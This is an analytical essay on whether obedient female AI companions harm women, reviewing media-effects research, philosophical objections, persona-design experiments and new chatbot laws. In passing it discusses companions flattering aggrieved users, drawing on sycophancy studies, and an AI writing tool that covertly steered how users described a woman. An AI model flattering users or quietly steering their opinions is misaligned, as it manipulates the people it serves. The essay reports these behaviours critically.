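Research on venting contradicts the outlet theory's assumption that expressing anger uses it up. In 2002 Brad Bushman, who co-wrote the review of sexualised media, had students insulted and then let some of them hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them. Those who hit the bag ended up angrier and more aggressive than students who had sat quietly for a few minutes. In 2024 Sophie Kjærvik and Bushman combined 154 studies of ways to manage anger and found that calming activities, such as breathing exercises and meditation, reduced anger, while activities that raise the heart rate made almost no difference on average.

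A man who comes home from an argument with his ex-girlfriend and shouts at Hannah is in much the same position as the students who thought about their critic, so these findings are a strong objection to Kuyda's claim about anger. They are less relevant to her claim that playing out a fantasy replaces the real behaviour, since someone can have a violent fantasy without being angry at anyone.

Time with a chatbot could in principle replace time a man would otherwise spend harassing women online. *Sex Doll Specifications versus Human Body Characteristics* (2024) cites research in which doll users reported less sexual activity, including risky sex, and suggests that dolls may serve as outlets. But having less sex with other people doesn't mean being less aggressive towards them. No study in this literature has followed aggressive men and found that they treated women better after acquiring a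 doll.

### How far the findings transfer

Studies of the older media give a rough starting estimate of companions' effect on sexism. The averages of 0.04 for games and 0.11 for sexualised media correspond to 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Games are a reasonable comparison for Hannah's appearance but a poor one for her conversation, because most game characters don't respond to what a player says about women. Pornography is the closest comparison when she takes part in sexual scenes, especially violent ones. Dolls are the best comparison for attachment, but the doll studies can't show whether owning a doll changes people's attitudes or whether people with certain attitudes are more likely to buy one. Companions also differ from all three in ways that could make their effect larger or smaller than this estimate.

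Hannah answers her user, so he takes part in an exchange instead of watching one, which should strengthen her influence. Bègue and colleagues cite an experiment in which children who played a violent game were more aggressive afterwards than children who only watched it. But Burnay and colleagues found no larger effect for games (0.12) than for film (0.19) or print (0.14). The formats also differed in content, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactivity. Hannah's influence should also depend on what she says. If she objects to an insult, her user gets practice at being refused, which might even do him good.

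Memory probably strengthens a female companion's influence too, since a character who remembers last week's quarrel seems more like a person and can bring it up again. Games, films and dolls have nothing comparable, and no one has tested how a companion's memory affects users' attitudes to women.

Of the ways AI companions differ from games, pornography and sex dolls, flattery has the best evidence behind it. A companion may tell a man that he was right about his ex-girlfriend, which a pornographic film doesn't do. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy did not measure attitudes to women, but they are a good reason to expect a companion to influence users more than a game does, at least men who already have a grievance.

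A film can give a man new ideas, but Hannah mostly reflects his own because he shapes her character. She may therefore have less influence than a film on a man with no hostile beliefs, and more on one who writes such beliefs into her description. Researchers haven't tested this with companions. The nearest evidence is a 2009 study, described by Harper and colleagues, in which pornography use was linked to deviant sexual behaviour only in people who scored highly for psychopathy. If companions work similarly, their average effect could be small even if their effect on a minority of users is large.

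Longer use should increase any effect that accumulates. The game surveys offer a partial test. Breuer and colleagues found no relation between hours played and sexism, and in the French survey, five extra hours a day went with a difference in sexism of only about 0.13 standard deviations. But those hours included racing and football games, whereas every hour with Hannah is spent with the same persona. Trials of companions have not yet measured how that affects sexism.

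Users know that Hannah is software, which should make her influence weaker than a real girlfriend's. That knowledge gives less reason to expect her effect to be weaker than a game's, because players also know that their characters aren't real. Pornography usually shows real women, and the average effect was somewhat larger for film than for games, but the margins of error overlap. No one has directly tested whether reminding users that a companion is software changes what they learn about women from it.

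Finally, many users want affection more than control. If people rehearse whatever they do, a man who is kind to Hannah every evening is practising kindness. This should weaken any harmful influence, but the doll research doesn't show that it does, because it linked humanlike dolls to hostility only among men who treated the doll as a partner. A man can feel affection for an artificial woman and still resent real ones. Researchers would have to follow affectionate and controlling users separately to find out whether affection reduces that resentment or increases it.

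## Can an obedient female character be wrong even if it changes no one's attitudes?

Some critics would object to Hannah even if a large trial found that months with her had no effect on how men thought of women or treated them. Racist propaganda wrongs the people it caricatures even if nobody who sees it becomes more racist, and Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, argue that AI girlfriends wrong women in a similar way. Philosophers writing about sex robots had already made related arguments about symbolism and character.

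### From a product to a message about women

Holdier and Weirich's argument has roughly five steps:

1. AI romance products treat users as customers and give them control over a partner who can't reject them.
2. That partner usually plays the part of a woman.
3. By offering such a partner as a desirable girlfriend, the product ranks women as lesser and gives users permission to treat them that way.
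4. Ranking a group as lesser and permitting its mistreatment is unjust in itself.
5. So the product wrongs women even if no user changes.

The first step describes how the products work. Hannah never loses interest, gets tired or leaves, which Holdier and Weirich call "relational invulnerability". If she disappoints her user, he can alter her personality, complain to customer service or post a bad review, which is more control than anyone owes a human partner.

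Holdier and Weirich compare these terms with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of signs that someone is treating a person as an object. Hannah exists to serve a purpose, another character could replace her, she makes no choices of her own, and the user in effect owns her. They accept that this probably does no injustice to Hannah, because software has no autonomy to deny. They are concerned that she plays the part of a girlfriend, and real girlfriends have autonomy.

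The third step is the most controversial, and it relies on a theory of what people do by speaking.

### How a product could count as a speaker

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the meaning of an utterance, the act performed by saying it, and its effects. When a football referee calls "offside", the word has a meaning, the call stops play, and a fan may throw a bottle in response. Earlier sections looked for effects, like the thrown bottle, but Holdier and Weirich's claim is about acts, like the referee's call.

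Holdier and Weirich use two of Austin's categories of speech act. A "verdictive" gives an authoritative judgment, as a referee does. An "exercitive" changes what is allowed, as when a parent sets a bedtime. In 1993 the philosopher Rae Langton used these categories to analyse pornography as speech that subordinates women. Holdier and Weirich argue that an AI girlfriend ranks women as "non-player characters", the computer-controlled figures in a video game who exist for the player's benefit. They argue that it also permits users to treat partners as things made to order.

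One objection is that a chatbot doesn't mean anything by what it writes. Löhr points out in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that statements and promises create commitments, and that it is unclear who is committed if Hannah promises never to leave. Holdier and Weirich reply that Hannah's sentences need not count as speech on their own. A traffic light doesn't understand anything, but a transport authority uses it to order drivers to stop. They argue that the whole product similarly conveys a view of romance through its menus, settings and replies. The app Anima, for example, let users set a girlfriend's personality on sliders, including one from "shy" to "flirty". The company's designers chose such features, so they bear much of the responsibility for the message.

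The traffic light also reveals the argument's main weakness, because it works only if the authority behind it has the power to direct traffic. A fan who shouts "offside" from the stands has ruled on nothing. Holdier and Weirich suggest three ways a companion app might get authority over how people treat women:

- **Popularity.** If these products came to dominate dating, they would help set its norms. The Chinese chatbot Xiaoice had over 660 million users by 2020, though not all of them used it for romance.
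- **Endorsement.** A large technology company could lend its standing to the product. Holdier and Weirich found no public link between Google or Meta and such products in 2024, but xAI has since released Ani.
- **Silence.** In conversation, a remark that nobody challenges becomes something everyone takes for granted. A user who moves the slider goes along with the idea that a girlfriend's personality is his to set.

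The appeal to silence fits today's products best, but it shows only that an unchallenged assumption changes what is acceptable within that conversation. To show that treating a real woman this way has become more acceptable anywhere else, Holdier and Weirich would need evidence about norms outside the app, which is close to the question about effects that they wanted to avoid. They reply that even without proof that the products have authority, we know what the products would permit if they had it. This reply supports the claim that Hannah's message is demeaning, but not the stronger claim that it lowers women's standing.

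### What the debate on sex robots adds

Kathleen Richardson launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015. In *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'*, she objects to the model of a relationship that developers build into these robots. She was responding to David Levy, who had compared buying a sex robot to paying a prostitute. She argues that in prostitution only the buyer counts as a person with a point of view. One buyer she quotes compared prostitution to "renting a girlfriend or wife", which almost literally describes a subscription to Hannah.

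Danaher, Earp and Sandberg reply in *Should we campaign against sex robots?* that Richardson's picture of sex work is selective, since some research finds mutual respect between sex workers and regular clients. They add that customers often ignore the feelings of massage therapists and carpenters too, which is a reason to change how customers behave rather than to abolish the work. They also take her main worry to be how people will come to treat each other, and if they are right, much of her argument depends on such effects.

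Sparrow (2017) argues in *Robots, rape, and representation* that designers of lifelike female sex robots face a dilemma. If the robot can refuse sex, some users will ignore the refusal and act out a rape. If it always consents, it represents a woman who never refuses, and the belief that women are always available is one of the ideas people use to excuse rape. Sparrow concludes that there may be no ethical way to build a sex robot modelled on a woman.

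An obedient Hannah has the second problem. But the dilemma is less severe for software, because the app can stop writing a sexual scene when a text character ends it. The user can't overpower her, although he may be able to delete the refusal from her description.

Sparrow also argues from virtue ethics, which judges people by their lasting dispositions as well as their actions. A man who regularly enjoys acting out cruelty shows that he is cruel, even if he never hurts anyone. Sparrow doesn't think kindness works the same way, since patting a robot dog does not make someone kind. He returned to this asymmetry in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020), and Coeckelbergh challenged it in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* (2021). If Sparrow is right, abusing Hannah can reflect badly on a man even though being gentle with her does not reflect well on him.

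Isaac Shur extends the argument about character to users who are never cruel. In *Should Men Be Ashamed of Their AI Girlfriends?* (Blog of the APA, 2026), he argues that a chatbot gives these men detailed control over someone who flatters them, which they can't get from a person. He argues that wanting this from a "girlfriend" signals a desire to treat women as objects.

To draw that inference, Shur needs evidence that users want women to resemble the chatbot. Someone may enjoy playing chess against a computer because it never gets bored, without wanting human opponents to be like that. In the *Secret Soulmates* survey, many frequent users wished their partner behaved more like their AI companion, but this is only weak evidence of such a desire.

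Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *Automating Sexual Injustice* that female sex robots follow men's fantasies and pornographic stereotypes, and so discredit what women know about their own sexuality. Helton (2026) argues in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* that some relationships with chatbots are bad in themselves because of how they mimic friendship. Her objection applies equally to Daniel, so it gives no special reason to worry about female characters.

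### Objections and replies

A novelist can write a submissive wife without recommending submissiveness, and readers can enjoy a murder mystery without approving of murder. Sparrow has some sympathy for this view, but notes that people do condemn racist representations and sees no reason to exempt sexist ones. Hannah also differs from a character in a novel because the company offers her to the user as his girlfriend. Holdier and Weirich concede that if people generally treated these apps as games unrelated to romance, the apps might no longer give anyone permission to treat women badly.

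Even if the message is objectionable, users may say that their fantasies are private. In *Sex Lex Machina*, Suk Gersen (2019) says that how far the law can interfere depends on whether sex with a robot counts legally as masturbation, an intimate relationship or non-consensual contact. But an act can be open to moral criticism even if people have a legal right to do it. Mulert (2026) imagines a man who lives and dies alone on a desert island and acts out rape with a robot built for the purpose. He can't affect anyone, yet many people would still think he was doing wrong. Mulert's explanation is that the man disrespects real women by turning their suffering into entertainment.

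Some couples also act out rape scenes by agreement, which many people find less troubling. Mulert argues that the difference is that the partners negotiate limits and can stop at any time, so they respect each other's choices even while pretending not to. Programming a robot to negotiate first would not help, because there would still be nobody to respect. This reasoning may also explain Sparrow's asymmetry, since a person can show disrespect for people who are absent, but genuine respect needs someone to receive it.

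Mulert's argument applies to the Replika user who pretended to hit his AI girlfriend, at least for readers who share the intuition about the island. It hardly applies to a man who tells Hannah about his day, because he isn't simulating a wrong.

A different objection is that symbols have no fixed meaning. Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, accepts that many sex robots would currently represent women as always willing to have sex. But he argues that designers could remove this symbolism, for example by making a robot that sometimes refuses, and that societies could come to see the robots differently. Paying a spouse for sex seems insulting in many cultures, but among the Merina of Madagascar it is a sign of respect. The Fore of Papua New Guinea honoured their dead by eating them, which spread a fatal brain disease, so they had good reason to find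 another way of showing respect. Danaher had earlier suggested that symbolism alone might justify outlawing some robots, but he now thinks the consequences should decide, because if the robots did enough good, people would have reason to change what the robots symbolise.

These examples show that a meaning can change, but they don't show that this one has. An insult's meaning also depends on culture, yet using it is still wrong while people understand it as an insult. Sparrow adds that one user can't change what an act represents by privately intending something else. Danaher's point is stronger as a reason not to treat symbolism as decisive, since a demeaning symbol might be worth tolerating if it helped people enough.

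Women build obedient AI boyfriends too, which seems to undermine the claim that these products are about women. Holdier and Weirich answer that a product could also objectify men, but that AI girlfriends fit an existing pattern in which men control and women serve. Shur says that women with AI boyfriends often report retreating from men who treated them badly, though he gives no figures. The history of inequality is a good reason to think AI girlfriends harm women's standing more than AI boyfriends harm men's. But if an app gives women and men the same sliders, it may suggest that any partner should be controllable, which would wrong both sexes, even if not equally.

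Many users are probably lonely rather than domineering. Shur agrees that lonely men deserve sympathy instead of shame, so his criticism covers only those who want control. Holdier and Weirich's argument doesn't depend on users' motives. Even if a user sincerely thinks of Hannah as his equal, the company is still selling him a partner who can't leave, so his loneliness doesn't excuse the company, though it may excuse him.

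Finally, a ban could deprive people with few alternatives of comfort. Danaher and colleagues mention people whose disabilities limit their access to sex. They also warn that enforcement could intrude on private life, and that past restrictions on pornography fell more heavily on gay and lesbian material. They prefer rules about design to a general ban. Holdier and Weirich ask whether giving isolated people software is just another way of abandoning them. That is a fair criticism of a society, but it does little to help someone who has nobody to talk to. The loss of comfort is a strong objection to a ban but a weak defence of obedience, because a companion can be comforting without agreeing with everything.

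### Which arguments new data could change

Some of these arguments depend on what users think of women, but not all of them require the product to have changed their minds.

| Argument | What it depends on | Does it depend on users' attitudes to women? |
|---|---|---|
| The product ranks women as lesser (Holdier and Weirich) | What the company offers, how people understand it, and whether it has authority over norms | No |
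| The character expresses disrespect (Sparrow) | What most people think the character represents | No |
| Acting out a wrong disrespects its victims (Mulert) | What the user acts out, and in what setting | No |
| Using the character reveals a vice (Sparrow, Shur) | What users enjoy and want | Yes, on attitudes they already hold |
| Only the buyer counts as a person (Richardson) | How developers model the relationship, and whether users apply that model to people | Partly |
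| The consequences should decide (Danaher) | Benefits and harms to users and other people | Yes, on whether attitudes change |

A trial that found no influence on users would remove one of the main harms that Danaher wants to weigh, and would weaken Richardson's case. It would not affect the argument about character, which a survey of users' motives could test. The most relevant data for Holdier and Weirich's argument are about the products. If AI girlfriends began to refuse requests and end relationships for reasons the user couldn't override, the argument's first premise would be false, even if every user were hostile to women.

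## Which alternative designs have been tested?

A companion that could refuse requests or leave would avoid some of the moral objections to Hannah, but it might also drive users away or leave their views of women unchanged. Researchers have tested several alternatives to the obedient female persona. Most studies, including those of neutral voices, neutral faces and robots that refuse orders, measured only people's opinions of the voice, face or robot. Three projects also measured beliefs about women or girls: an experiment on answering sexist abuse, a test of messages that contradict stereotypes, and a trial of a dating simulator.

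### Voices and faces meant to be neutral

UNESCO wanted companies to look into a neutral "machine gender", which works only if people hear a neutral voice as neutral. Mooshammer and Etzrodt tested whether they do in an online study of 343 German speakers. They adjusted the pitch and formants of one synthetic voice to make a male, a female and an ambiguous version, and called all three Kim, a name that Germans give to both sexes. Each participant heard one version talk about aeroplanes, penguins or love, then rated its gender from 1 (male) to 5 (female).

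The ambiguous voice scored 2.82 on average, close to the midpoint of 3. But only 20 per cent of the 113 people who heard it chose the midpoint, while 46 per cent leaned towards male and 34 per cent towards female. Most leaned only slightly, and about a quarter of listeners chose an end of the scale, compared with about 90 per cent for the ordinary male and female voices.

Different listeners hear different genders in an ambiguous voice like this one, so it doesn't remove gender. If the concern is that a whole population hears a woman taking orders, a voice that a third of listeners hear as more or less female is better than one that nearly everyone hears that way.

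Listeners have heard some other voices intended as neutral as mostly male. In *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants*, Längle, Schlögl and colleagues (2024) tested German-speaking assistants with female, male and nonbinary voices that offered a pen or a word-processing program for sale. Listeners rated the nonbinary voice as male in 105 of 161 ratings, nonbinary in 40 and female in 16. For the other two voices, 150 of 157 ratings matched the intended gender. Mooshammer and Etzrodt also cite a robot study in which 64 per cent of 50 participants heard a supposedly ambiguous voice as male. The best-known neutral voice, Q, did better. Its designers placed it where men's and women's pitch ranges overlap, and two of its producers said that half of some 4,500 listeners found it ambiguous, with the rest divided equally between male and female.

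Some of these differences come from the answer options listeners were given. In earlier research, listeners who had to choose between categories usually gave an ambiguous voice a definite gender, while those who could use a graded scale expressed uncertainty. A company that tests a neutral voice by asking "male, female or other?" may therefore conclude too quickly that the voice does not sound neutral.

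Listeners assign a gender partly because they have long practice at sorting voices into two groups. Mooshammer and Etzrodt suggest that fitting an unusual voice into one of those groups takes less effort than forming a new one. People also look for other clues, such as a name, a body or a job. Such clues can have a strong effect. In experiments with pictures, people more often saw a face with mixed Asian and white features as Asian against a Chinese background, and as white against an American one.

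Mooshammer and Etzrodt also expected the topic of conversation to affect which gender people heard, but whether Kim talked about aeroplanes or love made no significant difference. However, listeners who considered the topic female rated the voice about two points more female than those who considered it male. The researchers treat this as an effect of the topic on how people heard the voice. It could easily run the other way, since a listener who thinks a woman is speaking may find the text more feminine, and the randomly assigned topics had no clear effect themselves. The listeners' own gender and their stereotypes about men and women made no detectable difference either.

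The ambiguous voice seemed slightly less capable than the others. On traits related to getting things done, it scored 2.97 out of 5, against 3.21 for the male voice and 3.25 for the female one. Only the difference from the female voice was significant at the usual threshold. On warmth, it scored between the two. Companies may not want to accept even this small disadvantage in an assistant, especially as Martin and Mason found that people were less willing to buy a genderless one.

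*The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) tested whether neutral designs appeal most to non-binary people. Its participants were 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people in the United States, Britain and Ireland. They saw nine computer-generated faces (three masculine, three feminine and three neutral), described as prototypes for a virtual assistant. They rated how likeable, assertive, warm and attractive each face seemed and how willing they would be to interact with it.

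The gender of the face made no significant difference to any rating. Non-binary participants did not prefer the neutral faces, and they liked all the faces less than women and men did. Their average willingness to interact was 2.77 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.20 for women and 4.52 for men.

Reina and colleagues conclude that designers should stop looking for neutrality and offer customisable, gender-diverse faces that mix masculine and feminine features. The idea is reasonable, but they did not test it. All nine faces in their experiment lay on a single scale from masculine to feminine, and the researchers cropped them at the forehead and left out hair, clothes and voice. The experiment also did not include an assistant without a face, so non-binary participants may have been less keen on virtual assistants in general.

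The case for diversity is stronger for voices. Reina and colleagues describe Sam, a synthetic voice that its makers designed with non-binary and transgender people. In a large study, non-binary listeners were significantly more likely to prefer a non-binary voice than cisgender listeners were. Mainstream users may at first find such voices "strange" or "unintelligent", according to the same line of research. A company can offer Sam as one of several voices without making everyone use it.

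None of this research shows whether neutral designs reduce sexism. Reina and colleagues gave participants a short version of the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, but used the scores to explain how people rated the faces. Non-binary participants scored much lower on hostile sexism (1.12, against 2.82 for men and 2.76 for women), and the gaps in the ratings shrank when the researchers adjusted for this and related attitudes. Everyone saw all three kinds of face before completing the inventory, so the scores can't be used to tell whether a neutral face leaves people less hostile than a feminine one. Mooshammer and Etzrodt measured stereotypes only to see whether these affected how people heard the voice. A neutral voice and face also wouldn't make Hannah less obedient.

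### Answering abuse

By 2020 the big assistants had stopped thanking people for insults and mostly brushed them off. In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021) asked whether a female character would do better to answer back. This is the experiment with children that Hitron and colleagues mention, and it measured beliefs about girls as well as opinions of the robot.

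The participants, 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a Swedish school, watched a video of Sara, a robot head with a woman's face and voice. In the video, Sara tells two young people about robotics at a university in Stockholm. She says she would especially like to work with girls, because "the future is too important to be left to men". A young man then insults her. In the version for pupils aged 13 and over, he swears at her and says girls should be in the kitchen. In the version for younger pupils, he calls what she said stupid.

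Sara gave one of three replies. The first was a reply Siri used at the time, "I won't respond to that". In the second, she argued that teams of men and women make better robots. In the third, she called him an idiot (or stupid, for the younger pupils) and said she wouldn't want to work with him anyway. Pupils answered questions about girls, computing and robotics before and after the video, and the table shows the statistically significant changes.

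| Sara's reply | Beliefs about girls and computing | Interest in learning about robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to respond | No significant change | Fell among boys |
| Gives a reasoned argument | Boys agreed less that girls find computing harder | Fell among boys |
| Insults him back | Girls agreed more that encouraging girls is important | Fell among girls |

The boys' change is the most interesting result for this subject because it suggests that a female character who stands up for herself can weaken a stereotype. But their agreement fell only from 1.66 to 1.41 on a scale from 0 to 4, or about 0.2 standard deviations, and only 41 boys saw that version. The study also involved at least twelve before-and-after comparisons, across two beliefs, two sexes and three replies. Correcting for these would require a p-value below about 0.004, which the girls' result (p = 0.002) would meet but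 the boys' (p = 0.023) would not.

Winkle and colleagues also compared each group's answers with its own earlier answers, not with the other groups' answers, so they did not show directly that arguing works better than refusing to respond. Because Sara was always female, the study can't separate the effect of her gender from the effect of the argument. A male robot, or a poster making the same argument, might have persuaded the boys just as well.

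Girls rated Sara as most expert, trustworthy and caring when she argued, and least so when she refused to respond. Boys' ratings did not differ between the replies. Girls who saw her reply with an insult became less interested in robotics, and Winkle and colleagues suggest that some may have imagined this authority figure berating them too. Interest also drifted down in every other group, which they attribute partly to boredom. Comments in Swedish tended to call the insult excessive, while those in English, presumably from pupils with an international background, tended to approve of it.

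The pupils were bystanders, whereas Hannah's user would be the person at fault. Onlookers may learn from a reply that only annoys the man who provoked it. But the pupils saw one exchange lasting seconds, while a companion could object every time. The experiment also did not test replies that try to calm the user or ask what is wrong, and these might suit a companion better than a debate.

### Who is allowed to refuse?

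People may react differently to a refusal depending on whether a man or a woman delivers it. In *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) tested this with 118 Americans, 64 men and 54 women, who watched videos of a small robot teaching two people to play the board game Battleship. The robot was either Bob or Alice, and the two versions differed only in name, voice and subtitle colour.

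When one player leaves to take a phone call, the other asks the robot for something improper, either a hint about how to win (the minor request) or to check the absent player's wallet for money (the serious one). The robot refuses either indirectly, by questioning whether the player should really be asking for that, or with a rebuke: "You shouldn't ask me to do that. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply and rated how likeable, harsh, direct and polite the robot was.

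The clearest result is that people wanted the force of a refusal to match the seriousness of the request. They found the rebuke too harsh for the hint and the indirect question too mild for the wallet. This agrees with earlier research and would apply to Daniel as much as to Hannah. Users would probably find either of them unreasonable for treating a tactless remark as a threat, and weak for answering a threat with a gentle question.

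Reactions to the robots also appeared to depend on gender. Men tended to like Bob more after he delivered a rebuke, and Alice less. The rebuke's effect differed significantly between the two robots (p = 0.002), but none of the separate comparisons was significant, so it isn't clear that the rebuke made men like Alice less. Women instead preferred a robot that refused someone of its own gender. Participants also thought the robot was too polite when it refused a man, which suggests that they would have accepted a firmer refusal of a man than of a woman.

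These findings need caution because the study allowed so many comparisons. Jackson and colleagues' design had five factors, including the participant's gender. A full analysis would involve 31 tests for each rating, or 124 for all four, and about six of those would look significant by chance alone. The 118 participants were also split by their own gender, the robot's and the player's into eight groups of about 15. The researchers describe the results as a complicated interplay, and the fairest reading is that female robots may be judged more harshly than male ones for refusing, at least by men.

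A later, larger experiment, published by Galatolo and colleagues in 2023 and summarised by Reina and colleagues, had broadly similar results. In it, 400 people watched male or female robots challenge stereotypes about either women in science or fathers and parental leave. Viewers generally found the male robots more credible. Viewers, especially men, also gave the female robots less credit for defending women. The boys in Winkle's study did not rate Sara lower for arguing, but they all saw a female robot, so her ratings can't be compared with a male robot's.

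If men do like a female character less when she refuses, companies that adjust their models according to users' ratings would gradually make Hannah more compliant and leave Daniel freer to object, even if nobody there wanted a submissive woman. A low rating after a refusal may then reflect the stereotype that the refusal was meant to challenge. Jackson and colleagues did not test whether hearing a female robot refuse changes how people see women. Nor, judging by Reina and colleagues' summary, did Galatolo and colleagues.

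### Contradicting stereotypes

An assistant could also keep its persona unchanged and dispute what people say about women. People often respond badly to correction, so the main questions are whether this works and whether they tolerate it.

*From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* describes the largest test. Its 1,247 American participants read ten short exchanges in the style of social media. One group saw only harmless subjects such as hiking. The other three groups also saw five stereotypes, for example that women are bad at science, each followed by a reply written by ChatGPT. The reply was either a noncommittal remark, a fact that contradicted the stereotype, or a reminder that anyone can have the trait. Everyone then took an implicit association test linking men with careers and women with family, and rated their agreement with five sexist or egalitarian statements.

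Neither kind of correction had a significant effect on implicit or stated bias. Stated bias was already low, averaging 17 out of 100, which left little room for improvement. Because people may hide such views, the survey also asked about them indirectly. Half the participants saw four innocuous statements, such as one about preferring beer to wine, and half saw the same four plus a stereotype. Participants reported only how many statements they agreed with, not which ones. The difference between the two halves' averages estimates the share who accept the stereotype. By this measure, about 11 per cent thought that men are better leaders and about 42 per cent that women are better caretakers. Corrections did not lower these figures, and men who had read that anyone can have the trait admitted to more bias than other men.

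The researchers found more encouraging results when they divided participants by age and sex. Facts seemed to reduce implicit bias in people over 35 (p = 0.01) but to increase it in younger women (p = 0.09). However, the researchers use a 10 per cent threshold for significance. Comparing two kinds of correction with the control group in eight groups (two sexes, two age groups and their four combinations) takes 16 tests, and one or two would be expected to pass that threshold by chance. This evidence is too weak to justify showing facts to older users and withholding them from younger ones.

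Participants rated the corrections at about 65 out of 100 for enjoyment and about 64 for effectiveness. A company that asked its users whether such messages worked would therefore get a favourable but wrong answer. Participants who held more stereotypes, the people such a company would most want to reach, enjoyed the corrections less and thought them less effective, with correlations of about −0.25 and −0.28.

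The five messages appeared in a feed and were addressed to somebody else. A companion that knows its user might be more persuasive, but it might also meet more resistance because it would be contradicting his own opinion. The paper cites an experiment on the social network X in which AI-written replies to people who had posted hateful content, appealing to empathy or warning of consequences, largely failed to change their attitudes. Images have not proved more reliable than text. In Sim and colleagues' research, counter-stereotypical images lowered implicit bias at first but had no effect in the last study.

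Liu and colleagues avoided open disagreement by changing the words that an AI tool suggested about Jennifer, the female job candidate. The average salary offers are another reason to doubt that masculine words, such as "analytical", closed her pay gap with John. Her salary was $984 below his with neutral suggestions, $356 below with masculine ones and $671 below with feminine ones. Stereotypically feminine suggestions should have widened the gap, but it was smaller with them too, so part of the change is probably noise.

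More participants trusted Jennifer with a difficult project when given masculine suggestions than when given feminine ones (98 compared with 75), but masculine suggestions showed no reliable advantage over neutral ones. People who accepted more of the suggestions were not consistently more favourable to her either, although one would expect them to be if the words themselves caused the difference.

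This design put almost no burden on users. Participants accepted 73 per cent of the suggestions about Jennifer, few guessed what the tool was for, and many praised it. However, they found Jennifer less pleasant to work with once they had described her as ambitious. The researchers see this as a possible backlash against women who depart from what others expect of them. Alice may have faced the same backlash for her rebuke.

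The experiment measured opinions of Jennifer, not of women in general. The method is also unobtrusive, which would be a drawback in a companion. If Hannah supplied kinder adjectives whenever her user described his ex-girlfriend, she would be steering his opinion of a real person without telling him, and he could reasonably resent it if he found out.

### A date with her own views

The character Marie is the closest thing to a tested alternative to Hannah. Her developers gave her hobbies, a life story and an assertive, empathetic and open-minded personality. David Lafortune of the Université du Québec à Montréal and his colleagues published the trial in *Archives of Sexual Behavior*, and Petrova (2026) reports on it in *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men*. The trial is one of the few studies of a romantic character to include the men people worry about and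 to measure their attitudes to women.

The team recruited 32 heterosexual Canadian men who had been single for at least a year and were unhappy about it. Each came to a clinic for one session of less than two hours and used Kindling, a website that imitates a dating app. He browsed computer-generated profiles of women, picked one and exchanged text messages with Marie, knowing that she was a program. They made small talk for 15 minutes, and for the next 15 he talked about his values, feelings and past relationships. In the last 15, Marie made clear that she wasn't interested in him. A psychotherapist sat in the room and discussed his thoughts with him between the stages.

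Unlike Hannah, Marie was not available to anyone who asked. The men generally felt more accepted, attractive and confident during the first two stages, and less so when she turned them down. But the rejection did not cause a spike in distress, and the therapist never had to step in to deal with panic or severe sadness. Several men said they had enjoyed the session and the chance to practise flirting without embarrassment. This is evidence that lonely men can tolerate, and even like, a character who says no, at least when they have agreed to it beforehand and can talk it over with a therapist.

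The men reported less loneliness, anxiety and sexual distress afterwards, and largely kept these improvements for three months. Their general hostility, rigid beliefs about gender roles and tendency to blame women for their romantic failures did not change.

The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the men's relief came from Marie. Some may have come from spending part of an afternoon discussing their feelings with a sympathetic professional. People also tend to volunteer for help when they feel particularly bad, so many would have felt somewhat better three months later without any treatment.

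The trial may also have been too small and too short to show a change in attitudes. If the men's scores before and after correlated at 0.7, a study of 32 people would reliably detect only an average change of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a smaller improvement or deterioration could have gone unnoticed. One session is very little time to change a belief that a man may have held for years. The trial does suggest that loneliness and resentment can change independently, as Petrova's account of the unchanged beliefs implies. Evidence that a company's customers are less lonely therefore does not show that they resent women less.

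The trial also doesn't show whether Marie's assertiveness helped, because every man met the same version of her. To test this, the researchers could randomly assign half the men to a version who agrees with everything and accepts another date, keep the therapist and the three conversations the same, and ask both groups about their attitudes to women again after three months.

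## What persona guidelines does the evidence support, and what does the law require?

Governments have begun to regulate AI companions, mainly to protect children and people in crisis. Some of the new rules restrict flattery and simulated romance, which are central to a character like Hannah. But the laws of California, New York and China don't mention a character's gender, and of the three, only China's law limits how far a companion may go to please an adult.

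### State laws in the United States

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. More will probably follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

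All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to direct users who mention suicide or self-harm to sources of help. Most add duties towards minors, such as taking reasonable measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation. Washington also forbids companions from claiming to be human to any user, including adults. Connecticut forbids companies from offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

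Most of these rules have little effect on an adult with an AI girlfriend, and California's first law on the subject, SB 243, is an example. Its text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Hannah fits this definition. A voice-controlled speaker doesn't, unless it sustains a relationship or is likely to provoke an emotional response, so the law leaves out most of what UNESCO criticised. When the user is an adult, the law's only requirements for Hannah's behaviour are that her company have a protocol for users who mention suicide, and state that she is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think she was human.

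A stricter Californian law, SB 1119, will replace SB 243's duties towards minors. Known as Adam's Law, it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Most of its duties begin in July 2027.

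The text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), describes several of Hannah's habits. With a child, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- using excessive praise or flattery
- claiming to understand the child through a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them.

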